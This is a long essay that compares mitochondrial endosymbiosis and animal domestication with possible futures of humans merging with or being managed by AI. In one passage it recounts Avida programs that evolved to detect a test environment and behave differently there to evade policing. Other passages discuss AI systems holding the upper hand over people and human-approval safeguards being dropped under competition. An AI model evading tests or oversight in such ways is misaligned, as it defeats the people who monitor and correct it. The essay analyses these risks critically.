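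Mitochondria in most animals are vulnerable to this ratchet because their genomes rarely recombine (exchange parts) and each cell contains a limited number of them. Mitochondria also copy their DNA often and package it less thoroughly than the nucleus does. The ratchet is less of a threat in most other eukaryotes, including plants, because their mitochondrial genomes do recombine. Even in animals it does not always destroy the genome, and most animals have kept the same 13 protein-coding genes in their mitochondria.

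A gene that has disappeared altogether is harder to recover, because recombination can only rearrange the DNA that remains, so the gene would have to come from outside. Free-living bacteria often pick up DNA from other bacteria, but mitochondria hardly ever gain working genes. In one of the few known cases, the mitochondria of a group of corals acquired a gene called *msh1*, probably from a virus. To live alone again, a human mitochondrion would need to recover at least hundreds of genes. Many of those have vanished, and others now work in the nucleus under the host's control. The host cannot easily return to living alone either, because most eukaryotic cells die without mitochondria.

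### The nitroplast

*Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) reported a much younger merger. The alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a bacterium, UCYN-A, that turns nitrogen gas into ammonia, which living things can use. The researchers concluded that UCYN-A had become an organelle, still at an early stage of its evolution, and named it the nitroplast. No other eukaryote was previously known to have an organelle that does this.

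According to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, the bacterium and its hosts have evolved together for about 91 million years. The nitroplast has lost its genes for capturing carbon and for photosynthesis that releases oxygen, but it has a full set of genes for using nitrogen. Its genome is about 1.4 million base pairs long, about 85 times as long as human mitochondrial DNA. Each alga has a single nitroplast, which divides when the alga does, so both daughter cells get one.

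The strongest evidence that the nitroplast is an organelle comes from its proteins. Tyler Coale compared the proteins in isolated nitroplasts with those in the whole alga, and found that the alga makes about half of the nitroplast's proteins and labels them for delivery, as Berkeley Lab (2024) describes. The American Society for Microbiology's *Beyond Endosymbiosis* puts the number of probable imports at over 350. They include enzymes for making amino acids and the building blocks of DNA, which the nitroplast can no longer make by itself. In the announcement from UC Santa Cruz (2024), Coale's colleague Jonathan Zehr said that bacteria on this path "start throwing away pieces of DNA". This need not be deliberate, because a gene can disappear once the host's proteins have made its loss harmless.

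Later work has mostly supported the claim. *Living together*, a 2026 review, accepts the nitroplast as a true organelle and the fourth known case of its kind, after mitochondria and two photosynthetic organelles. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* found that related strains lack the same genes, which suggests that their hosts also make up for what is missing. But the bacterium depends on the alga more than the alga depends on it. In the laboratory, the alga can lose its nitroplast if given another form of nitrogen. The bacterium had never grown in culture on its own as of 2021, when *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* reviewed the attempts.

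Since the 1980s, many biologists have used the import of host proteins to distinguish organelles from endosymbionts, but *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) questions whether a stable merger requires either protein import or gene transfer. The diazoplast, a close relative of the nitroplast, has become a permanent compartment inside certain diatoms, another group of algae. If a bacterium can become a permanent part of a cell without much exchange of genes or proteins, the sequence that mitochondria followed is not the only one possible.

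### Mutual benefit or captivity

Biologists have traditionally described partnerships like these as mutualisms, in which each side leaves more descendants than it would alone. Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon challenged this view in a 2017 essay, "Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual". The benefit to the host is often easy to measure, but biologists may only be assuming that the smaller partner benefits. *Endosymbiosis* (2022) cites Keeling and McCutcheon when noting that even with mitochondria, the harms and benefits are uncertain and depend on which partner is considered.

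Living species provide some evidence for their view. *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, can carry green algae that feed it by photosynthesis. The Microbiology Society's *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?* reports that these algae grew better alone than inside the host at every level of light. When the light was strong and each alga produced more, the host kept fewer of them. UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017) describes another pond organism, *Euplotes*, that takes in bacteria it needs to survive, then replaces them with fresh ones. Keeling compared the bacteria's position to "death row", because they are safe and well fed only for a time.

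That comparison fits mitochondria badly. *Euplotes* can collect new bacteria from the water, but a human cell has no outside supply of mitochondria. Cells destroy individual mitochondria all the time, yet the lineage has continued for about two billion years and now exists in nearly every eukaryote.

Dependence can also arise without any benefit to the host. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, describes "addictive" relationships, in which a microbe becomes part of an essential process in a host that had managed well without it. Removing the microbe then kills the host, even if the microbe never helped it. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* mentions experiments in which researchers infected cells with parasitic bacteria, and several years later the cells could no longer live without them. So the fact that mitochondria and their hosts cannot live apart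 does not show that either is better off than its ancestors were.

Defenders of mutual benefit point to how such partnerships probably begin. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* argues that an exchange of products is a likelier start than a parasitic invasion, because infection harms the host and selection should work against it. The main worry about this account is cheating, since a microbe that took its partner's products and gave nothing back might do better than one that cooperated. *Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation* found that whether cheats win depends on what the partners exchange. Cooperators eventually outcompete cheats when each partner feeds on waste that would otherwise slow the other's growth, but cheats win when each has to use its own resources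 to make and release enzymes that help the other. The paper also acknowledges that no other exchange of this kind among bacteria and archaea is known to have led to one living inside the other.

These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a relationship can change. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes how a host might begin by exploiting its partner and both might later benefit. A mutually beneficial relationship could also become exploitative. So even good evidence that the ancestors of mitochondria benefited from the first exchanges would not show whether mitochondria benefit now.

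Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled what happens after two partners have become inseparable. Selection acts on the symbionts (the smaller partners) in two ways. Within a host, those that take more for themselves outbreed the others. Among hosts, those with helpful symbionts leave more offspring. Let *N* be the number of hosts, *K* the number of symbionts in each, and *m* the chance per generation that a host picks up a symbiont from elsewhere. Let α be the strength of the benefit to the host from each step towards cooperation, and β the strength of the cost to the symbiont. Symbionts then evolve to serve the host only if

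α*N* > β(2*Nm* + *K*).

If costs and benefits are equally strong, each host has 1,000 symbionts and none ever move between hosts, there must be more than 1,000 hosts to keep the symbionts from evolving to exploit them. If one host in ten picks up an outsider each generation, the threshold rises to 1,250. If half of them do, the symbionts evolve to exploit their hosts no matter how many hosts there are. Hosts meanwhile evolve to extract more from their symbionts, and in many runs of the model the two effects cancelled out, leaving the hosts no better off.

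Mitochondria pass almost entirely from parent to offspring, so in this model they are good candidates for cooperation. "Cooperation" here means that the symbiont helps its host and reproduces less as a result. Lynch and colleagues also call this same outcome enslavement. Mitochondria presumably have no experiences, so "captivity" can only refer to their reproduction and their inability to leave.

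Whether mitochondria gained reproductively from the partnership depends on what they are compared with. They are vastly more numerous than their ancestors could have been when it began. But some of their free-living relatives are among the most abundant organisms in the ocean, so the lineage may not have needed a host to succeed. Their inability to leave is a much stronger reason to consider them captives, though most hosts cannot leave the partnership either.

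### Conflicts that remain

Mitochondria and the rest of the cell depend on each other, but they can still conflict. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, and in mammals the egg usually destroys the few that arrive with the sperm. One explanation is that inheritance from one parent limits competition between different mitochondria. In a cell with mitochondria from both parents, a variant that copied itself faster could spread even if it produced less energy. Another explanation is that inheritance from one parent helps selection remove harmful mutations. Both could be true, but neither explains every species, since some inherit mitochondria from the father or from both parents.

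Inheritance through mothers also creates a new conflict, because a mitochondrion in a male normally leaves no descendants. Many flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds, but most of these pass on their mitochondria only through seeds. In well over a hundred plant species, biologists have found mitochondrial genes that stop a plant from making pollen. If the plant then makes more seeds, these genes spread. Plants pass on nuclear genes through pollen as well, so selection favours nuclear "restorer" genes that block the mitochondrial ones and restore pollen production.

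In animals, a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males can persist because selection on females does not remove it. Biologists call this the mother's curse. One such mutation in fruit flies can make males sterile while leaving females fertile. In humans, Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a form of blindness caused by mitochondrial mutations, affects men several times as often as women. This difference means that selection acts only weakly against much of the harm the mutations do, though it does not prove that they spread because of this conflict.

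In baker's yeast, the conflict occurs inside single cells. Yeast can live by fermenting sugar, so it survives even when its mitochondria stop working. Strains with this defect grow slowly and are called "petite" because they form small colonies. In some petite strains, the mitochondrial DNA has lost most of its genes but contains many repeats of the sequences where copying starts. When such a cell mates with a normal one, nearly all the offspring can end up with the defective DNA. This DNA spreads inside the cells even though it slows their growth.

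## The proposal that humans and AI could merge as two microbes did

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Paul Rainey, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes in some detail how humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual. His model is the complex cell, which arose when two microbes that had reproduced separately came to reproduce as one. He argues that a person and a personal AI device could do the same, and that a simple social rule would be enough to start the process. He thinks a human version of the beehive is close to impossible, but he calls a union with AI "imminently realizable".

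### How a rule could turn a person and a device into one unit

Like algal colonies, pairs of partners can evolve as units only if they vary, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them. Selection among pairs cannot explain how these properties first arose, because it cannot begin until the pairs have them. Rainey proposes that they arise through ecological scaffolding, in which something outside the pairs imposes the properties on them at first.

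Rainey illustrates this with single-celled organisms in a pond. They use up the oxygen in the water, so cells grow better at the surface, where they need reeds to hold on to. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat that eventually grows too heavy and dies. A cell from a surviving mat then colonises the empty reed. The cells have no inborn ability to form a body, but the gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, the death of one mat makes room for another, and each new mat resembles the one its founding cell came from. Mats that last longer start more new mats, so cells that make glue can outcompete others in the long run, even though they grow more slowly. Eventually the mats may evolve a life cycle of their own and no longer need the reeds, a step Rainey calls endogenization.

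For humans, laws or customs would take the place of the reeds. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Their AI devices also vary, because each learns from its own user, but devices have no offspring. Under Rainey's rule, everyone would have to have an AI device, and people who have a child would have to copy what their own device has learned to a new one for the child. The child would then inherit both genes and algorithms. If some pairs of person and device leave more children than others because of how the two interact, selection acts on the pairs, without anyone having to put AI into human DNA.

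Rainey thinks some of this happens already. Parents hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions still on them, and apps influence whom people meet, how they look after their health and where they travel. He leaves open whether a child's algorithms should come from one parent or both, but mitochondria suggest to him that one parent would work better because it would limit conflict.

Much of this is also true of hammers, since they affect people's survival and people pass on their designs. Rainey accepts the comparison but points out that a hammer can barely respond to its user, whereas an AI system learns from a person and reacts at once, so each can keep adjusting to the other. This makes AI a better candidate for merging with humans than other tools, but inheritance is still necessary. If a device adapts perfectly to its owner but isn't passed on, it contributes nothing to the next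 generation of human-AI pairs.

At first, the AI would depend completely on people, but people could still live without it. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people dependent too, until the partnership no longer needs the rule. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) adds that selection would favour traits that help the new unit "irrespective of negative consequences for the lower-level units". He also worries about who would write the rule. A political party or religious group could require its followers to use only AI that promotes its goals, and he can even imagine AI systems demanding a monopoly over their users.

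### The red and green bacteria

Rainey's paper includes an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains were genetically identical except that one made a green fluorescent protein and the other a red one. Rogers and McConnell filled 60 wells with equal mixtures of the two, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used these to start 60 new communities. In one version they chose at random, and in the other they chose the communities closest to an even mixture. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or ten weeks.

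When the choice was random, green cells took over every community because they grow faster. The mixture persisted when Rogers and McConnell selected for it, because selection among communities outweighed the green cells' advantage within each one.

This is good evidence that an outside rule can keep two partners together when competition would otherwise eliminate one, but not that the partners come to need each other. Rainey relies on a computer model to predict that they would evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (2020), Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells. In each generation they removed the 200 communities furthest from an even mixture, and mutations could change how fast the cells grew and how strongly the two colours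 competed.

For the first few dozen generations, selection only preserved the least bad communities, most of which were far too red. From about generation 1,000, the communities became more alike, as those with the right mixture more reliably produced others like themselves. The average community reached the target by generation 7,000. By then, a community that started with the wrong proportions corrected them as it grew. Rainey reports that this ability lasted after the outside selection stopped.

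The result supports Rainey's claim that inheritance can evolve in a partnership that starts without it. But the cells evolved a way of limiting each other's numbers, and either colour could still have lived alone. The relationship was also one-sided, since blue cells ended up with almost no effect on red ones. So neither the experiment nor this simulation produced the mutual dependence that Rainey expects between people and AI.

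Selection in the experiment was also extremely strong. Matching it in humans would require half of all person-device pairs in each generation to leave no children, purely because of how the person and device interacted. Any realistic selection on people would be much weaker, so its effects would take longer to appear.

### Thirty-five generations take nine centuries

*X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* derives an average human generation of about 28 years from data on hunter-gatherers, but uses 25 years in its own calculations. The experiment's 35 cycles correspond to 875 years of human reproduction at 25 years per generation, or 980 years at 28. In the simulation, 1,000 generations passed before the communities clearly improved, which would take people at least 25,000 years, and 7,000 generations would take 175,000. These figures are not forecasts,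 because the simulation used invented traits and mutation rates, and selection can work faster on differences that people already have. But a process that depends on some families having more children than others will probably need centuries to change people much.

AI companies replace their leading models within months. If a new model came out every six months, 50 would appear in one 25-year generation and 1,750 in 35 generations. A child's device would run on a very different model from the one the parents had at the same age. Rainey anticipates this in his magazine essay, where he expects hardware and operating systems to change quickly but argues that parents need to pass on only what the algorithms have learned about responding to people.

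Copying is only a partial answer. A written record of someone's habits and preferences can move from one model to the next, but the new model may respond to it differently. The numerical parameters that a neural network has learned usually cannot move into a network with a different design. Copying also doesn't help when a company updates the model behind all its devices, because every pair of person and device changes at once. Selection among pairs needs differences between families that last from parents to children, and an update that reaches every family creates none.

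Because of the mismatch in speed, natural selection is unlikely to make people dependent on AI in the coming decades, but cultural change could. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* found that culture changes faster per generation than living species do, over every length of time it examined. People can come to rely on AI within a few years because schools teach with it or employers expect it, without any effect on how many children they have. This dependence should be easier to reverse than a mitochondrion's, since a society that has stopped teaching a skill can start again if someone remembers it or has written it down.

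It is therefore fair for Rainey to say "imminently" about the rule, which a government could adopt in a year, but not about the evolved individual that is supposed to result.

The rule would also have to stay in force until its effects could last without it. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, modelled particles that live in patches of limited resources and can either duplicate or leave for another patch. In the simplest version, the balance between duplicating and leaving evolved to suit the size of the patches. When the researchers changed the patches back, the balance evolved back too. The new balance became permanent only in a version where the particles could sense how crowded their patch was and respond.

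Doulcier and colleagues derive three conditions for permanence. For people and AI, these are that both an independent life and a dependent one would be stable without the rule, that independence would be unstable under the rule, and that the rule would last until the population had moved far enough towards dependence to stay dependent without it. A law that lapsed after two or three generations would probably fail the last condition. But if the model is right, a new kind of collective can arise in a small area with unusual conditions and then spread to places where it could never have started. A single strict state or sect could in principle be the starting area.

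### From inherited device to coordinating centre

In September 2025, Rainey returned to the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, an opinion article in *PNAS* written with Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier. A blog post by Bownds (2025) reprints the opening under the same title. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a global AI system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It might arise as much through economic competition as by design. It would advise people, mediate between them, learn from them and influence them in turn, and it would probably modify its own code in response.

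The 2025 article reverses the roles in the 2023 proposal, where the person carries the AI and it passes from parent to child much as mitochondria do. In the article, AI becomes an "informational center" that coordinates people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people provide "the reproductive, energetic, and embodied functions". This gives AI roughly the position of the cell's nucleus. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), a news brief from the Santa Fe Institute, where Hochberg is an external professor, describes humans as possible "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

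The two versions are compatible, because the earlier one is mainly about how AI gets from one generation to the next and the later one is about what controls the merged whole. An AI system could be passed down through families like a mitochondrion and still direct the people who carried it. Rainey had raised this possibility in his 2023 essay, fearing that humans would become the subordinate partner, "with little to prevent AI from holding the upper hand".

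The roles in the 2025 article fit the cell only loosely, though. Mitochondria supply energy, but they do not produce the next generation of cells. Humans would do both, so they would resemble the mitochondrion in supplying energy and the host in reproducing. Being the only part that reproduces would not by itself give humans a strong position, because a system that persists indefinitely does not need offspring, and it would need people to have children only if it depended on people.

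Rainey and Hochberg also acknowledge that the complex cell came from two lineages that had evolved separately, whereas people built AI. They think AI is more like agriculture or language in this respect, since both are human creations that went on to change human evolution.

Hochberg and Rainey describe the prospect in different tones. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release about their article, Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions reduced autonomy and led to more complex and stable organisation. Rainey wrote in 2023 that people today would probably be horrified, and that people already inside such a union would have little awareness of their ancestors' independence. Both could be right, because Hochberg is reassuring about the stability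 of the whole, while Rainey is worried about its members.

### Three routes, and how companies supply AI today

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) sets out more precisely what such a merger would require. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces a new component from within itself and then reproduces together with it. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey says that evolutionary theory offers a way to ask when AI remains a tool, when it becomes a partner and when it becomes part of a new individual.

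Lineages that arose inside an organism have turned out very differently. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils can spread from one animal to another. They began as ordinary body cells and now live as parasites, long after the animals they came from died. In experiments with microbes, however, mutant cells that exploited a simple group went on to found new groups, and so came to serve as its reproductive cells. The fact that people made AI therefore doesn't determine whether it would become a parasite or an integrated part of a larger whole.

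Rainey distinguishes three routes that human–AI relations could take. In one, central or widely distributed AI systems influence people but do not reproduce. Developers improve them over time by retraining and updating them. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such systems could change which people have more children, but people and AI would not reproduce together as a unit, so they would not form a new evolutionary individual.

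He puts the global system from the 2025 article in this category. By his own later criteria, the answer to that article's title question is therefore no, unless something more ties the system to human reproduction. He mentions, as a borderline case, institutions that let people have children only together with a particular AI system.

Another route starts with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as independent lineages. They could form partnerships with people, as two kinds of microbe might. Rainey expects these partnerships to have the usual problems. The AI lineages could develop interests that conflict with ours, and people would need some way of policing them to keep them cooperative.

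Policing an evolving population can be hard. In his 2023 essay, Rainey describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop fast-replicating programs from taking over Avida, a platform for evolving simple digital organisms. Ofria moved each mutant to a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that detected the test environment and paused their replication there. They passed the test, returned to the main population and took over. Ofria then varied the test environment at random, and the programs evolved a way around that too. The programs were short strings of code, so evading a test evidently does not require intelligence or a wish to deceive.

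The remaining route is the 2023 proposal, in which AI becomes an inherited part of human development. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Children already get devices and settings from their parents, but for a person and an AI to form a new individual, the AI would have to be passed on by a dependable rule, so that each combination produced others like itself.

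AI as companies supply it today is far from such a merger. A few companies train the leading models and run them mostly in their own data centres. Two unrelated families can use the same model, and a child who opens an account gets the current version, not a copy of what the parents' AI had learned. Some services remember facts about each user, and parents could hand those records down, but no law or general custom requires it. The company can also change or withdraw the model at any time.

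In the model by Lynch and colleagues, symbionts that often move between hosts evolve to exploit them. An AI company resembles such a symbiont because its income over the next few years hardly depends on how many children its customers have, although its AI models do not evolve in this way.

Rainey also describes a version that could happen much faster. Businesses compete, but they do not normally produce offspring that closely resemble them. That could change if a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system that someone could copy to a new site, where it would recruit new staff. Markets would then favour the combinations of AI and business that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey thinks these firms would tend to hire, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating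 Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt also treats organisations as the units that replicate, and notes that it is unclear how else people and replicating AI lineages could come under this kind of selection.

A firm could copy itself in months, so this version avoids the problem of nine centuries. But a transition in individuality requires the parts to lose their independent reproduction, and the firm's employees would still have their children outside it. The employees would also be easy to replace, because a copied firm could hire someone else, whereas an inherited AI would at least have a stake in the family it belonged to.

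Rainey concludes that having created AI would give people no protection, because selection on a whole does not depend on where its parts came from. He thinks people could end up like mitochondria, in an "essential but subordinate role". How reassuring "essential" is depends on what people would still be needed for.

### What people would still contribute

The microbiologist and novelist Joan Slonczewski had asked this in 2013, in the Ultraphyte post about humans as the mitochondria of their machines. Slonczewski compares the movement of mitochondrial genes to the nucleus with the way people have handed one ability after another to technology. Clothes replaced thick fur, and writing and computers took over much of what memory did. Each time a computer masters a task, people decide that the task was never truly human. Slonczewski worries that people may lose more this way than they seem to,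 since memory is closely tied to imagination.

The post is partly hopeful. Slonczewski thought machines were extending people more than replacing them, and noted that humans still switched them on and off, "well… sometimes". Mitochondria also made complex life possible, and machines with humans inside might lead to something just as remarkable. But Slonczewski ends by asking what essential contribution would remain human, and mentions two possibilities from fiction: a human brain that runs a spaceship, in Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, and the people who serve as a power supply in *The Matrix*.

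Lost skills are easier to recover than lost genes, which weakens the comparison between them. A gene that has vanished from a lineage is very hard to recover, but a child whose parents cannot remember a telephone number is born with much the same capacity for memory as anyone else. When people hand tasks over to machines, they mostly give up practice, which they could resume. It is less certain that they could do so in time if the machines failed or stopped serving them.

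One reader of the post answered that computers could not match the leaps of imagination in human art. Another expected people to make very little themselves and to remain as the "admirer and judge" of what machines produced. The second answer is harder to overturn with better technology, because even a machine with better judgement would not be supplying a human's judgement.

### An evolutionary individual need not have a single mind

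People have a point of view to lose, so it matters whether joining an evolutionary individual would also mean joining a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that whether a group is an evolutionary individual and whether it is a single mind are separate questions. Many biological collectives are units of selection without being thinking individuals. A person and an AI system could also come to think together very closely without ever reproducing as a pair.

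Shi ranks human–AI relationships on five levels. At the first and lowest, a person uses AI for a particular task and could give it up without changing how they think. At the second, which Shi considers common today, AI organises or retrieves information for people who still set the goals and judge the results. At the third, which Shi describes as emerging, people and AI have stable routines in which each regularly responds to the other. At the fourth, which Shi describes as possible with AI agents, shared records make their future behaviour depend on their joint history.

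The highest level is a shared mind in a fairly strict sense. The person and the AI would maintain the same representations of events over time, use them for many purposes, and revise them together in light of the person's goals and values. For example, someone's memory of a meeting might change the AI's record of it, and the record might later change how the person remembered the meeting and what they planned next. Shi would count this as evidence for the highest level if it happened reliably across many kinds of task and the person could still correct mistakes. He considers that level "not established" at present. Heavy reliance is not enough, because a navigation system can become indispensable to a driver and still be an external aid.

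If Shi is right, people could become parts of a larger evolutionary unit while keeping separate minds, with their own wishes and capacity to suffer. They would then be much worse off than mitochondria if the larger unit treated them badly. Closer mental integration would not necessarily help them, since an AI's faulty record of someone's life could shape that person's later decisions and self-image. Shi recommends that people always be able to reject, reinterpret or delete the memories an AI stores for them.

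### Whether mutual dependence would protect people

Some writers on AI-safety forums draw hope from mitochondria. They argue that if people and AI could not function without each other, neither could destroy the other without harming itself. One version of the argument concludes that partnership is the only lasting arrangement in which people still matter, by ruling out the alternatives. Open conflict ends when one side wins. AI under strict human control will not stay that way, because companies that give their systems more freedom outcompete the rest. Isolated AI is too useful to leave isolated, and rule by AI leaves people with no bargaining power.

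To bring about such a merger, supporters propose making AI depend on people. Moving money, using weapons or operating infrastructure could require approval from several systems under human supervision. Training could require regular feedback from many different people, and competition among many AI systems could keep any one system from dominating.

The argument by elimination has a serious gap, because showing that the other arrangements are unstable does not show that a partnership would be stable. Competition is supposed to undermine strict control because firms gain by giving AI more freedom. The same pressure would undermine a partnership, since a firm that dropped the human approvals would act faster than one that kept them.

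The long history of mitochondria gives the argument some support, because nearly all complex cells have kept them or a remnant of them, largely because each partner needs the other. But the host needs its partner only while it has no substitute. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lost their mitochondria after bacterial genes made them unnecessary, and the nitroplast's alga can lose its partner when it gets nitrogen elsewhere.

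Substitutes for people are likely to appear much faster than substitutes for mitochondria did. *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondria, got its replacement genes by a rare accident, whereas AI developers deliberately look for ways to automate what people do, as engineers once did with the work of horses. The two billion years that mitochondria have lasted in cells are therefore weak evidence that humans would keep their place in a merger with AI.

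People and AI may also depend on each other for only a limited time. At present AI depends on people to make its chips, supply its power and repair its data centres, while most people could manage without AI. If current trends continue, people will rely on AI more, and AI that runs factories and robots will rely on people less. In between, each could need the other for a long period. The argument that mutual dependence keeps people safe holds during that period, and people would be wise to use the time to secure protections that do not depend on their usefulness.

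Even while an AI system depends on humans, that dependence protects them less than the proposal's supporters suggest. Cells need mitochondria but destroy individual ones all the time. The system might need only a few million people, and might need them only to be alive and working, not free or happy.

The proposed safeguards also differ from a cell's need for energy, which no change of rules can alter. A bank transfer needs a human signature only because people insist on one and can stop transfers that lack it, which in biological terms is policing. This may well be good policy, but it works only while people have the power to enforce it, and the argument was supposed to settle whether they would keep that power.

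The role of judge, which one of Slonczewski's readers proposed, comes closest to a need that only humans could meet. An AI system that aimed to do what people would approve of on reflection could not replace them, because its goal would depend on their approval. But in that case the system's goals would be what protected people. An AI with other goals would have no use for a human judge, however much it had once depended on human labour.

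## Domesticated animals: numbers, traits and welfare

If AI systems came to manage people without merging with them, people would be more like a shepherd's flock than like mitochondria. The comparison with sheep is also more informative, because sheep can feel hunger, fear and pain.

### What counts as domestication

Domestication is lasting evolutionary change in a species that depends on another species which manages or houses it. Taming, by contrast, changes one animal during its life. A wild-caught elephant can learn to haul logs, but its calves will be born as wild as any others.

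Biologists disagree about what the dependence consists of. The usual test for domestication is whether people control an animal by feeding it, protecting it and choosing its mates. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, object that many animals everyone calls domestic fail this test. Between 76% and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and large populations of pigs, goats and cats thrive despite determined efforts to cull or sterilise them.

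Lord and colleagues instead define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that people create. They call a population domestic only if it could not sustain itself outside that environment. By this definition, bed bugs are probably domestic, even though people never wanted them, and horses are not, because herds do well without people.

On this definition humans cannot be domestic, since they create the environment themselves. That reasoning would be weaker if AI systems ran the farms, power grids and hospitals, because people would then live in surroundings that something else maintained. Under the control definition, AI would have domesticated humans only once it decided who had children with whom, whereas under the dependence definition it would have done so once the human population had evolved to the point where it could no longer sustain itself without AI. The second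 outcome would not require any AI system to intend it, just as people did not intend to house bed bugs.

### Breeding tame foxes

The best-known experiment on domestication began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know why so many domestic animals have traits, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, that their wild relatives lack. He suspected all these traits followed from breeding for tameness. According to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*, his team started with 130 farm-bred foxes, chosen because they shied away from people the least. In each generation, someone put a hand into every fox's cage and noted its reaction. The team then bred from the tamest foxes, about 10% of them according to *Human Social Evolution*. Nobody trained the foxes, because Belyaev wanted differences that were inherited rather than learned.

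Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment day to day, describes it in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Some foxes began to whine for attention, wag their tails and lick people's hands. These "elite" animals made up 2% of the sixth generation, 18% of the tenth, and about 70% of the foxes by the time she wrote. To check whether the change was genetic, she and Belyaev moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, and the pups behaved like their genetic mothers.

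Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's first foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. Mitochondrial DNA from all 24 of the Siberian foxes tested matched that of Canadian foxes. Popular accounts often describe the first foxes as wild, which would mean that ten years of breeding can turn a wild animal into something like a dog. But wild foxes rarely breed in captivity and often eat their young, so the farms had been favouring calmer animals for decades before Belyaev began. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, who later shipped 65 pairs to Russia, holding a farm fox.

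Belyaev's team therefore concentrated genetic variants that the farm foxes already carried. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* draws the same conclusion from how fast the foxes changed at first. When Belyaev tried the experiment with river otters, which were wild, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up. The fox experiment is still good evidence that strong selection can change animals' temperament within a few generations, if the population already varies and the breeder decides which animals reproduce.

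### The domestication syndrome and smaller brains

Biologists call the set of traits that interested Belyaev the domestication syndrome. Several theories would explain it by a single cause. One involves the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that contributes to many of the affected body parts. But Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on the syndrome and found no trait that all ten listed. Eight listed coat colour and seven listed brain size.

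They then set three conditions for a trait to count as a by-product of tameness. It has to appear or spread when selection for tameness begins, be more common in the selected animals, and be more likely to occur in tamer individuals. None of the reported traits met all three conditions in the foxes or in any of seven other species, often because nobody had collected the data. In the tame line of foxes, 9% had curled tails and 12% had white patches, compared with 1% for each in the unselected line. Ears that were slow to stand up, perhaps the most famous of the changes, occurred in 0.23% of tame foxes and 0.17% of unselected foxes.

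*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports part of this criticism. In a small sample of skulls, the two lines of farm foxes differed more from wild foxes than from each other, which means that much of the change had probably happened before 1959. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that the three conditions are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. But even sympathetic biologists accept a looser version of the syndrome. *The taming of the neural crest* reports that most domestic mammals have only some of the traits, and that dogs are the clearest case of the full set.

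Smaller brains are the trait that matters most for predictions about humans. Domestic mammals tend to have smaller brains than wild relatives of the same weight. A dog's brain has roughly three-quarters the volume of a same-sized wolf's. But these comparisons use wild animals living today, which have also evolved since the two lines separated. The fox experiment allows a better comparison because it has an unselected line from the same farms. When Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned 30 fox brains for a 2021 study, they found that the tame foxes' brains had not shrunk. Both the tame foxes and a line bred for aggression had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. Breeding for tameness therefore does not always shrink the brain, and something else about living with people may have shrunk the brains of dogs.

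A smaller brain would not mean a smaller capacity to suffer. According to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, the zoologist Helmut Hemmer described domestication as a general "decline of environmental appreciation", in which duller hearing and eyesight could make an animal's surroundings less stressful. That might spare a farm animal some fear, but it would not reduce the pain of an injury such as a broken leg.

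### Many animals, poor lives

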